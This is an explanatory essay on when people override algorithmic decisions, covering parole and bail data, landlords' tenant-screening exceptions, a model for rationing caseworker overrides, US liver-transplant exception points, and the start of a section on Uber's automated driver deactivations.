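Suppose 200 prisoners with identical records are all denied parole. If they were released, 20% of the 100 who have a family to return to would be re-arrested, as would 60% of the 100 who don't. The algorithm has no information about families, so the correct estimate for the whole group is 40%. A perceptive board overrides 40 of these denials, all for prisoners with families, and eight of those released are re-arrested. The algorithm now estimates a 20% risk for everyone with that record. If it releases all 200 of the next such group, 80 will be re-arrested, twice as many as predicted. If the board had chosen the 40 at random, about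 16 would have been re-arrested, and the algorithm's estimate would have been right.

The perceptive board made better decisions, but the algorithm learned something false from them. Weak bail judges might be more useful than strong ones for training an algorithm, because an override made without insight is closer to a random draw. But a judge whose overrides are no more accurate than chance can still choose systematically, for instance by favouring defendants who are polite or well dressed. The resulting data will be misleading only if those traits are related to reoffending.

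Favouritism towards a group can also distort the data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows in theory that an algorithm's bias depends on the form of the bias in the decisions it learns from. If officials deliberately favour one group, an algorithm trained on their decisions without correction may become biased. For example, if a board releases members of one group despite worrying signs that the files don't record, that group will have more re-arrests than others with similar files. The algorithm may then treat membership of the group as a sign of danger, and give later prisoners from that group higher risk scores because of the board's earlier leniency.

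The simplest fix is to record why the board made each exception. If members note that a prisoner has a family to return to, the algorithm can learn the 20% rate for prisoners with families without changing its estimate for the others. This works when the reason is something people can state and check, like Meehl's broken leg, and much less well when it is a general impression of someone's character.

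A lottery among prisoners denied parole would give cleaner data, but freeing some and holding others with identical records would be hard to defend in court. The board could get much of the same benefit by assigning denied cases to its members at random. Some members will be more lenient than others, so chance will affect who goes free even though a member has considered every release. Researchers can then compare the members' results, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. The method requires enough members with different release rates, and researchers would still learn little about prisoners whom even the most lenient member would never release.

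### Leniency in one direction

Two prisoners with the same score can be treated differently under any system that allows overrides. If officials can only be lenient, nobody ends up worse off than under the algorithm's default, which makes the inequality easier to accept, but it may still be racial. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. A rule against harsh overrides would have prevented this, but judges might still have been lenient mostly to white defendants. A court would need to publish its lenient overrides by race to show whether that was happening.

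An absolute ban on harsh overrides would also produce some terrible decisions. A prisoner with a low score might threaten to kill a former partner the day before release. The algorithm would have no record of the threat, but almost anyone would agree that it changes the risk. A sensible rule would let officials delay a release if they document a specific new fact and a second official agrees. Vague unease, which seems to account for many bad overrides, would still not be enough. The Allegheny evidence suggests that requiring a second signature may discourage people from departing from the default, which is the intention here.

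The ban also rests on the assumption that officials can't be trusted to notice when a score is too low, but the evidence for this varies by setting. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where clerical mistakes led to some wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low. The hotline staff, by contrast, were good at spotting scores that were too low but may have gone along with some that were too high.

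At the hotline, the rule would have conflicting implications. In parole, credit and admissions, overriding a denial both helps the person concerned and reveals an outcome. When hotline staff screen out a call, there is no investigation, so nobody learns what one would have found. The override that adds to the record is therefore a decision to investigate a family with a low score, which is harsh on the parents. A rule meant to give the algorithm more outcomes to learn from would let staff override scores to start investigations but not to stop them, while a rule meant to be lenient to parents would do the opposite. Neither would suit the county. Barring staff from investigating low scores would have prevented the corrections they made during the fault, and barring them from dismissing high scores would send investigators to families whom staff have good reason to leave alone.

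## Housing: exceptions by category and overrides from a limited budget

Bail judges and hotline staff make exceptions for one person at a time. Large landlords tend to decide in advance which kinds of bad record to overlook, so each exception covers everyone with that kind of record. Caseworkers who place homeless families have few good places to offer, so an exception today may use up one that would do more good next week.

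### Which records landlords forgive

American landlords check applicants' credit reports, criminal records and past evictions, and many larger ones pay a tenant-screening company to turn these into a score or a recommendation. More than 100 million people in the US have a negative record of some kind, according to *Getting to Home* by Greene, Kiviat and Yoon. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) objects that such systems can't understand context or weigh an individual's circumstances.

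*Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (Greene, Kiviat and Yoon, 2025) studied applicants whom landlords accept despite a bad record. It drew on interviews with 88 landlords, property managers and executives in and around Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Smaller landlords mostly judged each applicant themselves, while larger ones mostly applied rules set in advance. Both groups made exceptions, but Barbara Kiviat told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the exceptions under rules were "systematic" and made for "one category of person at a time".

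Landlords make exceptions partly because an empty flat earns no rent. If demand is weak, or most local applicants have some kind of record, a landlord who insists on clean files will lose more rent to vacancies than to bad tenants. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that landlords were also more willing to overlook a problem if they thought the applicant was not at fault, had reformed, or had done something unrelated to being a tenant.

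These judgements depend on familiar stories about why people fall into debt. Many landlords excused medical debt as bad luck and student debt as an effort to get ahead, but saw credit card debt as irresponsible. They became more lenient about foreclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, once many people blamed predatory lending rather than borrowers.

The exceptions don't necessarily correct mistakes in the score. In Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025), Greene recalls screening companies telling large landlords that medical debt helped predict missed rent. The landlords, who had no outside information about the applicants, told the companies to leave it out anyway. They chose to accept somewhat more risk because they either thought it unfair to count the debt or did not believe it mattered.

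Interviews are good evidence of how landlords explain their decisions, but weaker evidence of what they do. The landlords may have described themselves as more forgiving than they are, and interviews with 88 people in two areas can't show how common each exception is. The interviews also didn't test whether the tenants who got in through an exception paid their rent.

### How an exception becomes a rule

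A small landlord who finds a missed payment can phone the applicant and ask what happened, while executives at a large one have to imagine the explanation before anyone applies. They think of a sympathetic case, such as a student overwhelmed by loans, and ask the screening company to disregard that kind of debt. NYU Furman Center's *Furman Center Spring Speaker Series* (2024), which carries an abstract of an early version of the study, calls this kind of exception a "counter rule".

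The screening company can exempt medical debt only if the records already separate it from other debt. A medical bill in collection may have its own category on a credit report. But people in a medical emergency often put their costs on a credit card, as Greene points out, or fall behind on the card while they are off work. Their debt then looks like any other card debt, so the exemption does not help them.

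Evictions are harder still. Suppose 100 applicants have an eviction on file. Thirty of them lost their homes through no fault of their own, and 95% of those 30 would pay their rent reliably. Only 70% of the other 70 would. The average across all 100 is 77.5%, so a landlord who wants at least 85% will refuse them all. A landlord who talked to them might pick out most of the blameless 30, though some of the others would no doubt be convincing too. The larger landlords in the study made no exception for past evictions, because any rule that let in the blameless tenants would also have let in the worst ones.

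The rule therefore helps people whose trouble is common, well known to executives and visible in the data, but not people with an equally good excuse that is rare or hard to code. One employee of a large landlord described turning away a parent of two who was in debt after leaving an abusive relationship, and said that fair-housing law required the same screening for everyone. The law forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and disability, but it does not forbid leniency in itself. However, a company that makes exceptions one by one may have to explain why it made them for some applicants and not others, and a fixed rule is easier to defend.

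Case-by-case decisions are also unfair in some ways. Small landlords were more forgiving, even of serious criminal records, but applicants had to explain their records persuasively and get on with the landlord. Duke Law suggests that housing charities could coach people to explain their records sympathetically. This would help their clients but would also make a good explanation less informative, and applicants without a coach might look worse by comparison.

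Some large landlords also made exceptions for applicants with certain bad records if they paid a deposit of two months' rent instead of one. Applicants didn't have to explain their records or have a special code, but they did need the cash. A California law that took effect in 2024 caps deposits at one month's rent, so it may have closed this route for some of the tenants it was meant to help.

Category exceptions can't fix errors about individuals either. Karpinski (2025) writes in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* that screening programs routinely return incorrect, outdated or misleading information. A tenant whose file contains someone else's eviction needs a person to check that file.

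### An exception won in court

*A Home for Digital Equity* describes three applications, two in Massachusetts and one in Connecticut, that a tool from the screening company SafeRent rejected by formula. One of the Massachusetts applicants, Mary Louis, became a plaintiff in a lawsuit against SafeRent. According to Fortune (2024), the company argued that it wasn't responsible for discrimination because landlords made the final decision, but the judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground. If a landlord treats the score as final while the vendor treats it as advice, neither feels responsible for making an exception.

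The settlement bars SafeRent from putting its score in reports on certain applicants, including those who use a housing voucher. This is another exception by category, but it came from a lawsuit rather than executives' sympathy. It also has a practical basis, since public money pays part of a voucher holder's rent and old debts may therefore be less useful for predicting whether the landlord will get paid.

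One advantage of category exceptions is that landlords can learn from them. A landlord who ignores student debt for everyone gets a fairly representative group of tenants with student debt and can see how they pay. Hand-picked exceptions, like those of the perceptive parole board, are less representative. But the larger landlords refuse everyone with an eviction, so they get no such evidence about that group.

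### Saving an override for later

Case-by-case exceptions could reach people whom no category covers, but an organisation can seldom allow many of them. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a caseworker should ration them. In their model, a caseworker makes T decisions and may override the default in at most K of them. Each decision concerns one place and two homeless households. By default the needier household gets the place, but the other may benefit more from it. The gain from an override is the difference in benefit, or zero if the needier household would benefit more.

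The caseworker sees the gain in the current case but not in later ones. If there is no gain, the choice is easy, and all the remaining overrides carry forward. If there is one, the caseworker can keep the override, or take the gain and continue with one override fewer. In symbols,

V(τ, k) = μ + pV(τ − 1, k) + (1 − p)E[max{V(τ − 1, k), Δ + V(τ − 1, k − 1)}].

V(τ, k) is the total benefit the caseworker can expect with τ decisions and k overrides left. μ is the average benefit of following the default once, p is the chance that an override would gain nothing, and Δ is the gain when there is one. E means the average over possible gains. The caseworker should override only if Δ is at least

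V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is the value of having that override available for the decisions still to come.

Suppose a caseworker has one override for two decisions, and each decision has a one-half chance of offering a gain from using it. If the caseworker still has the override at the second decision, they should use it for any gain, because it is worthless afterwards. If every gain is 10, saving the override for the second decision is worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first decision only for a gain above 5. Every gain is above 5, so the caseworker uses the override on the first decision half the time.

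Now suppose that 90% of gains are 2 and 10% are 82. The average gain is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, so the caseworker uses the override in the first period only for a gain of 82, which happens 5% of the time. A caseworker who does this gains 8.85 on average, compared with 7.5 for one who takes the first gain that comes along. Being selective also leaves the override unused 47.5% of the time, compared with 25% when every gain is 10, so a manager shouldn't assume that a caseworker with overrides left over had no need of them.

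### Why the size of the gains drops out

If every gain in the second example were 100 times as large, the threshold would rise from 5 to 500. The caseworker would still skip the gains of 200, wait for the gains of 8,200, and use the override in the first period 5% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues prove this more generally. They write each household's benefit as a + sX, where X is a random number with a fixed distribution, a shifts every benefit by the same amount, and s scales their spread. When the caseworker compares two households, a cancels. Both the gain and the threshold are multiplied by s, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

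The rate of overrides at any point therefore depends on the shape of the distribution of X, on p, and on how many decisions and overrides are left. For example, if benefits follow an exponential distribution with mean b, the threshold in the two-decision case is b/2. The chance of an override in the first period is then ½e^(−1/2), or about 30%, whatever the value of b.

The shape of the benefit distribution matters mainly because it determines how much larger the largest gains are than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues simulated two decisions with lognormal benefits, which are mostly modest but occasionally very large. With the average benefit held fixed, widening the spread cut first-period override use from 32% to 20%. In another example, with 20 decisions and five overrides, the caseworker saved most overrides for the end when the distribution had rare, enormous values, but used them at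 a nearly constant rate when it had few extreme values.

This could explain why two offices with the same rules and number of overrides use their overrides so differently. One office may be more timid, or it may see a few cases that matter far more than the others.

### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. Because the city had not yet adopted a scoring formula that caseworkers could override, the researchers trained a short decision tree to predict each household's usual placement from 34 recorded facts. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override. An upgrade was a placement in transitional housing when the tree had predicted shelter, and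 a downgrade was the reverse.

The table shows how the odds of an override changed. The first two rows give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of households that left each type of housing in the previous week, which freed their places. Brackets mark estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

| | Upgrades | Downgrades | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 more exits from transitional housing | (+10%) | −19% | (−2%) |
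| 5.7 more exits from shelter | −16% | +16% | (−3%) |
| Monday, compared with Tuesday to Friday | (+14%) | +24% | +24% |
| December, compared with October | (−27%) | −45% | −41% |
| June, compared with October | (+3%) | −48% | −29% |

Overrides into a type of housing rose when places opened up there, although the evidence is weaker for upgrades than for downgrades. The total number of overrides hardly changed, because more upgrades meant fewer downgrades, and vice versa. Overrides were more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. A 24% increase in the odds would raise an override rate of 20% to about 24%.

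The results on openings fit the model, in which a caseworker gives up less by using an override when a place is open. But almost any theory in which caseworkers respond to scarcity would predict the same results, and Pokharel and colleagues treat them only as a consistency check.

They are even more cautious about explaining when overrides happen. In the model, caseworkers use overrides early if all the gains are similar, but staffing could produce the same pattern. Fewer people work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday. Extra cases on Monday would not by themselves raise the share that end in an override, but extra unusual cases would. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

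The direction of the overrides is another reason for doubt. In the model, caseworkers use their budget on upgrades. Yet the increases on Mondays and in October came mainly from downgrades, which keep households out of the scarce housing. The odds of a downgrade in June were about half those in October, while the odds of an upgrade were almost the same in both months. That doesn't look like caseworkers using up their upgrades early in the year. Even in the model's examples, caseworkers rarely use much of their budget early unless the gains are nearly identical.

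Some of these overrides may not have been case-by-case exceptions. Given one household that went to a shelter and one that didn't, the short tree correctly identified which was which about 76% of the time, while a more complex model did so 94% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues take this as a sign that departures from the tree followed consistent patterns and were not just noise. It could also mean that caseworkers had many unwritten exceptions by category, much like the landlords' counter rules. If they always upgraded a certain kind of family, for instance, each of those placements might count as a separate override of the short tree, even though nobody was deciding whether to save an override for later.

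*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), an earlier study of the same kind of decision, gives better evidence that the caseworkers knew something useful. It found that caseworkers mostly used discretion on households that seemed less vulnerable, and that those they moved to more intensive help benefited significantly more than randomly chosen households would have. These benefits are estimates, because each household received only one kind of help, but the finding is more favourable to human judgement than the evidence on most bail judges.

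### When a few exceptions are worth far more than the rest

Waiting matters more when there are more decisions. Suppose the gains are still 2 and 82, and still available half the time, but the caseworker has one override for 20 decisions. Using it on the first gain brings in about 10 on average. Waiting for a gain of 82, and accepting a gain of 2 only at the last decision, brings in about 53. Unlimited overrides would bring in 100, so a single well-timed override captures more than half of that. If every gain were 10, one override would capture only a tenth.

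An organisation in this position can therefore keep its exceptions few without losing most of their value. A limit also stops exceptions from multiplying, as they did in the allocation of donated livers. Pokharel and colleagues expect to see the pattern of saving overrides in places such as intensive care, where a rare override can prevent a disaster. They suggest that software should flag cases that might deserve an override and also help staff judge when to use one. For example, a caseworker could see how many overrides remain and how today's case compares with the strongest candidates from the past year.

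However, the caseworker has to recognise the large gains. If a caseworker spots nine out of ten of them but also mistakes one in ten small gains for large ones, half of the apparent large gains will be small, because small gains are nine times as common. The apparent large gains will then average 42, and waiting for one will yield about 36 instead of 53. That is still much better than using the override at once, but a caseworker with poorer judgement would gain less, and the weaker bail judges might do no better than chance.

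An office may also not notice that its gains are so uneven, just as a venture fund's records may contain no big winner. About 35% of the time, a record of ten past gains would not include a gain of 82, and the office would then advise its staff to use the override straight away.

Deadlines also cause problems. At the last decision in the example, the caseworker uses the override for a gain of 2 because the override is about to expire. If unused overrides carried over to the next month, the caseworker could keep waiting. A reviewer with a golden ticket has an easier task, because they can read all the proposals before choosing and don't have to guess what will come later.

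The model also leaves out what the organisation learns from using an override. With 20 decisions left, keeping the override for the next 19 is worth about 51, so the caseworker should not use it for a gain of 2. But if the case is unfamiliar, its result might improve the default for later ones. Using the override immediately would be worthwhile if it improved each of the other 19 decisions by more than about 2.6. An office that saves every override for an emergency would miss these chances to learn, so it would do better with a separate budget for exploratory cases.

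Saving overrides for later can also be unfair, because the same household might be refused in the first week and accepted in the last only because the threshold has fallen. Every override in the model also takes a place from a needier household. If the needier household would gain 3 points of welfare and the other would gain 13, the model counts a gain of 10, which assumes that a point is worth the same to both. An office that gives extra weight to need would find fewer overrides worth making.

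A large landlord could use a small budget of this kind alongside its category rules. If it refuses 1,000 applicants a year, it might let its property managers accept 20 of them because of circumstances that no category covers, such as debt left by an abusive partner. Managers would record the reason for each exception, and a central office would check the facts and compare the exceptions by race and other protected traits. The landlord would then track whether those tenants paid their rent. If one kind of reason kept recurring and those tenants paid reliably, the landlord could ask its screening firm to add a category for it and keep the 20 exceptions for more unusual cases.

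## Liver transplants: two decades of exception points

Since 2002, doctors in the American liver-transplant system have asked for exceptions to a formula, and other doctors have decided whether to grant them. The system has good records of this process, and requests that recur often tend to end up in the written rules. Livers are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down.

### A score based on blood tests

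The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score estimates a patient's risk of dying within about 90 days without a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the American rules, has used it since 2002 to offer livers to the sickest patients first. Children under 12 have a similar score of their own. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, give the original formula as

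MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43.

Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises when the liver stops clearing waste, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Scores run from 6 to 40. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 10 and an INR of 2 scores 30. A patient with a creatinine of 1, a bilirubin of 2 and an INR of 1.2 scores 11, and would score the same with a liver tumour because the formula doesn't account for tumours. But long before the liver fails, the tumour may spread too far for a transplant to help.

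Doctors can therefore ask for extra points, known as exception points, to raise a patient's score. Like Meehl's broken leg, a tumour is something other people can check, but it is much more common. In *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time Improve the Use*, Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann (2020) report that 20–25% of recipients had exception points for one stage of liver cancer.

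### Doctors who asked and boards that decided

At first, 11 regional boards of transplant specialists ruled on the requests. The rules specified how many points to give for liver cancer and a few other conditions. For anything else, the patient's doctor proposed a score.

Voigt, Zimmerman and colleagues studied 1,965 exception requests from 2002 in *New national liver transplant allocation policy* (2004). Boards denied 13% of requests for the listed conditions and 46% of the others. The blood-test score predicted which patients would die waiting, and adding the score the doctor had requested did not detectably improve the prediction. For conditions other than cancer, doctors requested increases of 15 points or more for patients whose blood-test scores averaged 12, and smaller increases for patients whose scores averaged 19. The doctors may have been requesting the score a patient needed to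 get a liver rather than estimating the risk of death.

The boards did better. Their doctors, who had no patient of their own at stake in the request, seem to have been able to tell who was in more danger. Among patients with unlisted conditions, 15% of those approved died waiting, compared with 9% of those denied, even though approval should have brought a transplant sooner. After adjustment for the blood-test score, the difference was not quite statistically significant.

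This comparison is possible because patients denied exception points stay on the waiting list, where the network records whether they die. Lenders and parole boards don't learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid or reoffended, but with transplants the unknown outcome is how long recipients would have lived without one.

The boards also differed in how often they approved requests. Prentice (2017), in *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board*, reports that in the year to June 2015 the strictest region approved 76% of requests and the most lenient approved 94%. Most regions had written their own criteria. The share of recipients who got their liver through an exception ranged from 29% to 61% across regions, though differences in their patients may explain some of that range.

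### Scores that kept rising

Many standard exceptions started at 22 points and rose every three months by an amount meant to match a 10% increase in the risk of death. Prentice calls this the "MELD elevator". Suppose five patients are waiting, and these increases have raised the score of patient E, who has liver cancer, to 28.

| Patient | Blood-test score | Score used | Place without E's exception | Place with it |
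|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 27 | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 25 | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 11 | 28 | 5 | 3 |

If three livers become available, E gets the third and C goes without. C may then have to become sicker to get one. If C gets a liver at a score of 31, the typical score at transplant goes up, and doctors with other exception patients have a reason to ask for more points. Patients whose exception points already increase over time keep gaining points until they reach the new level.

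Massie, Caffo and colleagues (2011) found in *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* that the share of candidates with exceptions for liver cancer grew from 10.5% in 2002 to 15.5% in 2008, and the share with other exceptions grew from 7% to 13.5%. From 2005, patients with exceptions had less than half the odds of dying on the waiting list compared with other patients with the same priority, so their exception points overstated their risk of death.

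*Evaluating Racial Disparities in Liver Transplant Rates for Patients With HCC* (Marshall, 2025) reports that in 2015 the network made liver-cancer patients wait six months for their exception points, then started them at 28 and capped them at 34. The wait also gave doctors time to notice an aggressive tumour before giving the patient a liver.

This change made it possible to test whether exceptions had been raising scores. In *Is Percentage Exception at Transplant a Driver of MELD Inflation?*, Schladt, Snyder and colleagues (2018) found that from 2006 to 2015 the share of recipients with exceptions closely tracked the median score at transplant (r² = 0.95). The share fell sharply in 2016, but the median in 2017 was the same as in 2013. They concluded that exceptions had not caused the rise and suggested that better care was keeping very sick patients alive for longer. Among patients with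 scores of 35 or more, the death rate on the waiting list roughly halved between 2006 and 2016.

The early correlation was weak evidence, since any two things that rise for a decade will correlate. The later test is also hard to interpret, because the network added blood sodium to the formula during the same period. A patient with an old score of 20 and a sodium level of 130 would score about 25 under the new formula. Such increases could have offset a drop in the median caused by the fall in exceptions.

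### One national board

On 14 May 2019 a single National Liver Review Board replaced the regional ones. It has separate panels for adult liver cancer, other adult conditions and children. Five randomly chosen reviewers consider each request, and at least four must approve it. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of approving a borderline case, the request has a 53% chance of passing, compared with 84% under a simple majority. A golden ticket for a research grant needs only one supporter, but requiring more agreement makes sense for liver transplants because the patient who loses the place may die.

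When the board refuses a request, the hospital can appeal to the same five reviewers, then to a nine-member team, and finally to the network's liver committee. Before the reform, hospitals could also press an override button that gave the patient the requested score anyway. The liver committee reviewed each use afterwards and could refer the hospital to a professional standards committee. By the time the network decided to remove the button, only one hospital had used it deliberately.

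Software took over the standard cases, in which patients met written criteria. Regional chairs had been approving more than 1,000 of these a year by hand. The boards had also been reviewing about 800 renewals a year, each because a hospital had once missed a deadline.

The reform also took most decisions about the number of points away from doctors, who had been poor at choosing it. A standard adult exception now gives a score 3 points below the area's median score at transplant. Reviewers should normally give the same score in non-standard cases, but they can give urgent patients a different one. A few conditions get higher scores. For instance, a blocked liver artery soon after a transplant can bring a score of 40.

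If the local median is 29, patient E gets 26. C keeps third place and the third liver, but D still drops from fourth to fifth. E's score stays at 26 unless the median changes, however long E waits.

Tying exception scores to the median also weakens the inflation loop. Suppose last year's recipients had scores of 25, 27, 29, 31 and 33. Adding an exception patient at 26 lowers the median from 29 to 28, whereas adding one whose score the elevator had raised to 32 would increase it to 30. An exception can still raise scores indirectly if D gets sicker while waiting and receives a liver at a higher score.

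In an area where most recipients have exceptions, the rule could push scores down. If 61% of recipients got livers at three points below the old median and the rest scored higher, that lower score would become the new median, and exception scores would fall by another three points. Patients without exceptions would then overtake patients with them, and scores would stop falling once exception patients were no longer the majority of recipients.

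Subtracting 3 points from the median was a compromise. Exception patients in most regions were already getting livers at scores about 3 points below the median, and the committee thought subtracting 5 would be too abrupt a change.

### Before and after the reform

*National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compares the two years before the reform with the two years from 4 February 2020. On that date the network also replaced its local distribution areas with circles around the donor's hospital, and the pandemic began soon afterwards. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the reform, the new distribution circles and the pandemic.

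Hospitals submitted 10,083 initial requests in the second period, down from 12,491. Software approved 3,239 of them, hospitals withdrew 76 early, and the boards received the other 6,768. Denials rose from 6% to 16% of all initial requests, and the boards denied about 24% of those they reviewed. Approval rates, including renewals, were 88% for the adult liver-cancer panel, 72% for the children's panel and 64% for the panel on other adult conditions.

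| | No exception | Liver-cancer exception | Other exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 9,585 → 12,364 | 2,595 → 2,001 | 2,093 → 913 |
| Median score at transplant | 29 → 30 | 28 → 26 | 30 → 27 |
| Transplants per 100 active patient-years | 49 → 71 | 70 → 57 | 91 → 105 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick per 100 patient-years | 17.5 → 18.4 | 17.9 → 17.3 | 13.9 → 18.1 |

The share of transplants going to patients with exceptions fell from 33% to 19%, a much larger drop than the committee had expected from its simulations. The extra transplants went to patients without exceptions. Their yearly death rate did not fall, but they spent less time waiting. Deaths and removals in this group fell from 12.6% to 11.2% of listings because patients faced roughly the same yearly risk for a shorter time.

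The reform's own effect is easier to see in data from before February 2020, when the new circles began. In Foutz's monthly figures, the share of the waiting list with an exception dipped after May 2019, then edged up among adults after the circles began. The reform therefore seems to have made exceptions somewhat less common, but these figures can't show how much of the later shift in transplants it caused.

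A small Canadian study examined the same scoring rule without the American circles. In *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Pouramin, Allen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 266 patients and linked the rule to fewer deaths among those without liver cancer.

Patients with the same score still face different risks. Among Americans with scores of 29 to 32 in the later period, those without an exception died or became too sick for a transplant at about six times the yearly rate of those with a liver-cancer exception. Dale and colleagues call for re-evaluating exception points to avoid overcorrection.

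Among patients denied an exception, the rate of death or removal doubled, from 10 to 20 per 100 patient-years, while the transplant rate barely changed. Comparing the two death-or-removal rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.01. Foutz calls the increase statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. The national board may have been refusing sicker people than the regional boards did, or the pandemic may have killed more of them. The denied patients' rate was close to that of patients who had no exception, so it doesn't show that the denials were wrong, but the increase is a good reason to examine the 64 deaths and removals one by one.

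Neighbouring hospitals could have different medians, so equally urgent patients could get different exception scores. The network corrected this in June 2022 by basing the median on transplants near the donor's hospital. An exception patient's exact score now depends on where each liver comes from. Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, found that transplant rates rose for all groups in the two years after the change, while death and removal rates hardly changed.

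### Denied requests for liver cancer

With the standard cases automated, reviewers mostly see the harder ones. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) covers 4,179 initial liver-cancer requests that went to the board between July 2022 and July 2024. Reviewers denied 15% of them. Denied patients had nearly three times as much AFP, a protein that many liver tumours release, as approved patients (44.9 against 15.5 nanograms per millilitre). They had only slightly more tumours (1.1 against 1.0 on average), and their tumours were only slightly larger (0.8 against 0.6 centimetres).

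Scott Biggins, a co-author who also chairs the network's liver committee, takes this as evidence that automation has not gone too far, because people still judge the complicated cases. The study suggests that reviewers were responding to medically relevant facts, but it doesn't show whether they set the right threshold for approval. Testing that would require following the denied patients and comparing them with similar patients whom other reviewers approved. Random assignment to reviewers makes this comparison feasible, as it did with bail judges. The 84% approval rate might also mean that software could handle more of these requests.

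### Exceptions that become rules

The first step in turning an exception into a rule is to give it its own heading on the request form. Before 2019, hospitals filed 40% of initial requests under "other", partly because the form did not accept some liver-cancer cases or rarer diagnoses. That share fell to 21% once the form had better options. When a diagnosis has its own heading, the network can count the requests, follow the patients and eventually write criteria for such cases. Nine diagnoses now qualify for automatic approval.

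Patients must renew an exception every 90 days. In September 2020 the network began letting software renew any liver-cancer exception that met the standard criteria, even if human reviewers had approved the first request. Renewals needing human review fell from 1,707 in a period of about seven months before the change to 317 in a similar period after it.

A mistake in a rule also affects every patient the rule covers. The elevator favoured thousands of liver-cancer patients for more than a decade, whereas a board that gives one patient too many points misdirects one liver. But analysts could measure the elevator's error, and the network could correct it for everyone at once. Scattered errors by 11 boards would have been harder to find and fix.

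Sometimes it is better to change the formula than to grant exceptions. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine, so MELD understated how ill they were. MELD 3.0, which the US adopted in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women and takes account of albumin, a blood protein, as UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) explains. Doctors don't have to request the extra points. The score for young children may need similar changes, since even after the reform 41% of recipients under 12 got their liver through an exception.

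The network has recently extended its written guidance to rarer conditions. OPTN (2024) added advice on bowel cancer that has spread to the liver and on cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, and gave its liver-cancer panel responsibility for other liver tumours. A board paper, OPTN (2025), proposed recommended scores for more of the non-standard diagnoses. Reviewers would still decide who qualifies, but would have less freedom over how many points to give. Schumacher's figures suggest that such guidance makes decisions more uniform. Scores at transplant varied less for two rare conditions, polycystic liver disease and a form of bile-duct damage, after new guidance on each, though few patients had either.

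People are still needed when there are too few past patients to base a rule on, or when the facts of a case conflict. One example is a patient whose cancer was too extensive for a standard exception but shrank after treatment. Under guidance from OPTN (2025), such patients may qualify if the cancer has not spread outside the liver or into major blood vessels and AFP is no higher than 1,000. A reviewer still has to judge whether the scans are convincing and the response is likely to last. New treatments will also keep producing cases that the criteria were not written to cover.

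Britain has a national panel that hears appeals for patients who don't meet the usual criteria for a liver transplant. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that the panel approved nearly nine in ten appeals over a decade, and that 90% of the transplanted livers were still working after five years. That is at least as good as the national average, but hospitals appeal only for patients they expect to do well, and nobody knows how the patients the panel turned down would have done with a transplant.

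Waiting for a person to review a request can be dangerous in urgent cases. American heart exceptions take effect before anyone reviews them, and *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* counts 115 people who received hearts on requests that boards later denied. The liver board usually decides first, and took about four days on average in its first two years under the new circles. Patients who cannot wait that long can enter the most urgent category immediately, and the committee reviews the decision afterwards.

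Automatic approvals also need some human attention, because the software relies on whatever the hospital enters. The network could send reviewers a random 2% of them, or about 120 cases a year at 2020–22 volumes. If reviewers would have refused many of those patients, the criteria are too loose. The network could also track how often reviewers approve each type of non-standard request. A type they nearly always approve is a good candidate for the next automatic rule, provided those patients face a higher risk than their blood tests suggest.

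## Uber's driver deactivations: the legal right to a human decision

According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software deactivated drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022, cutting off their income before anyone had looked at their cases. European law generally forbids companies to make such serious decisions by software alone, and the authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026.

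### The deactivations and the fine

Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and passengers' ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

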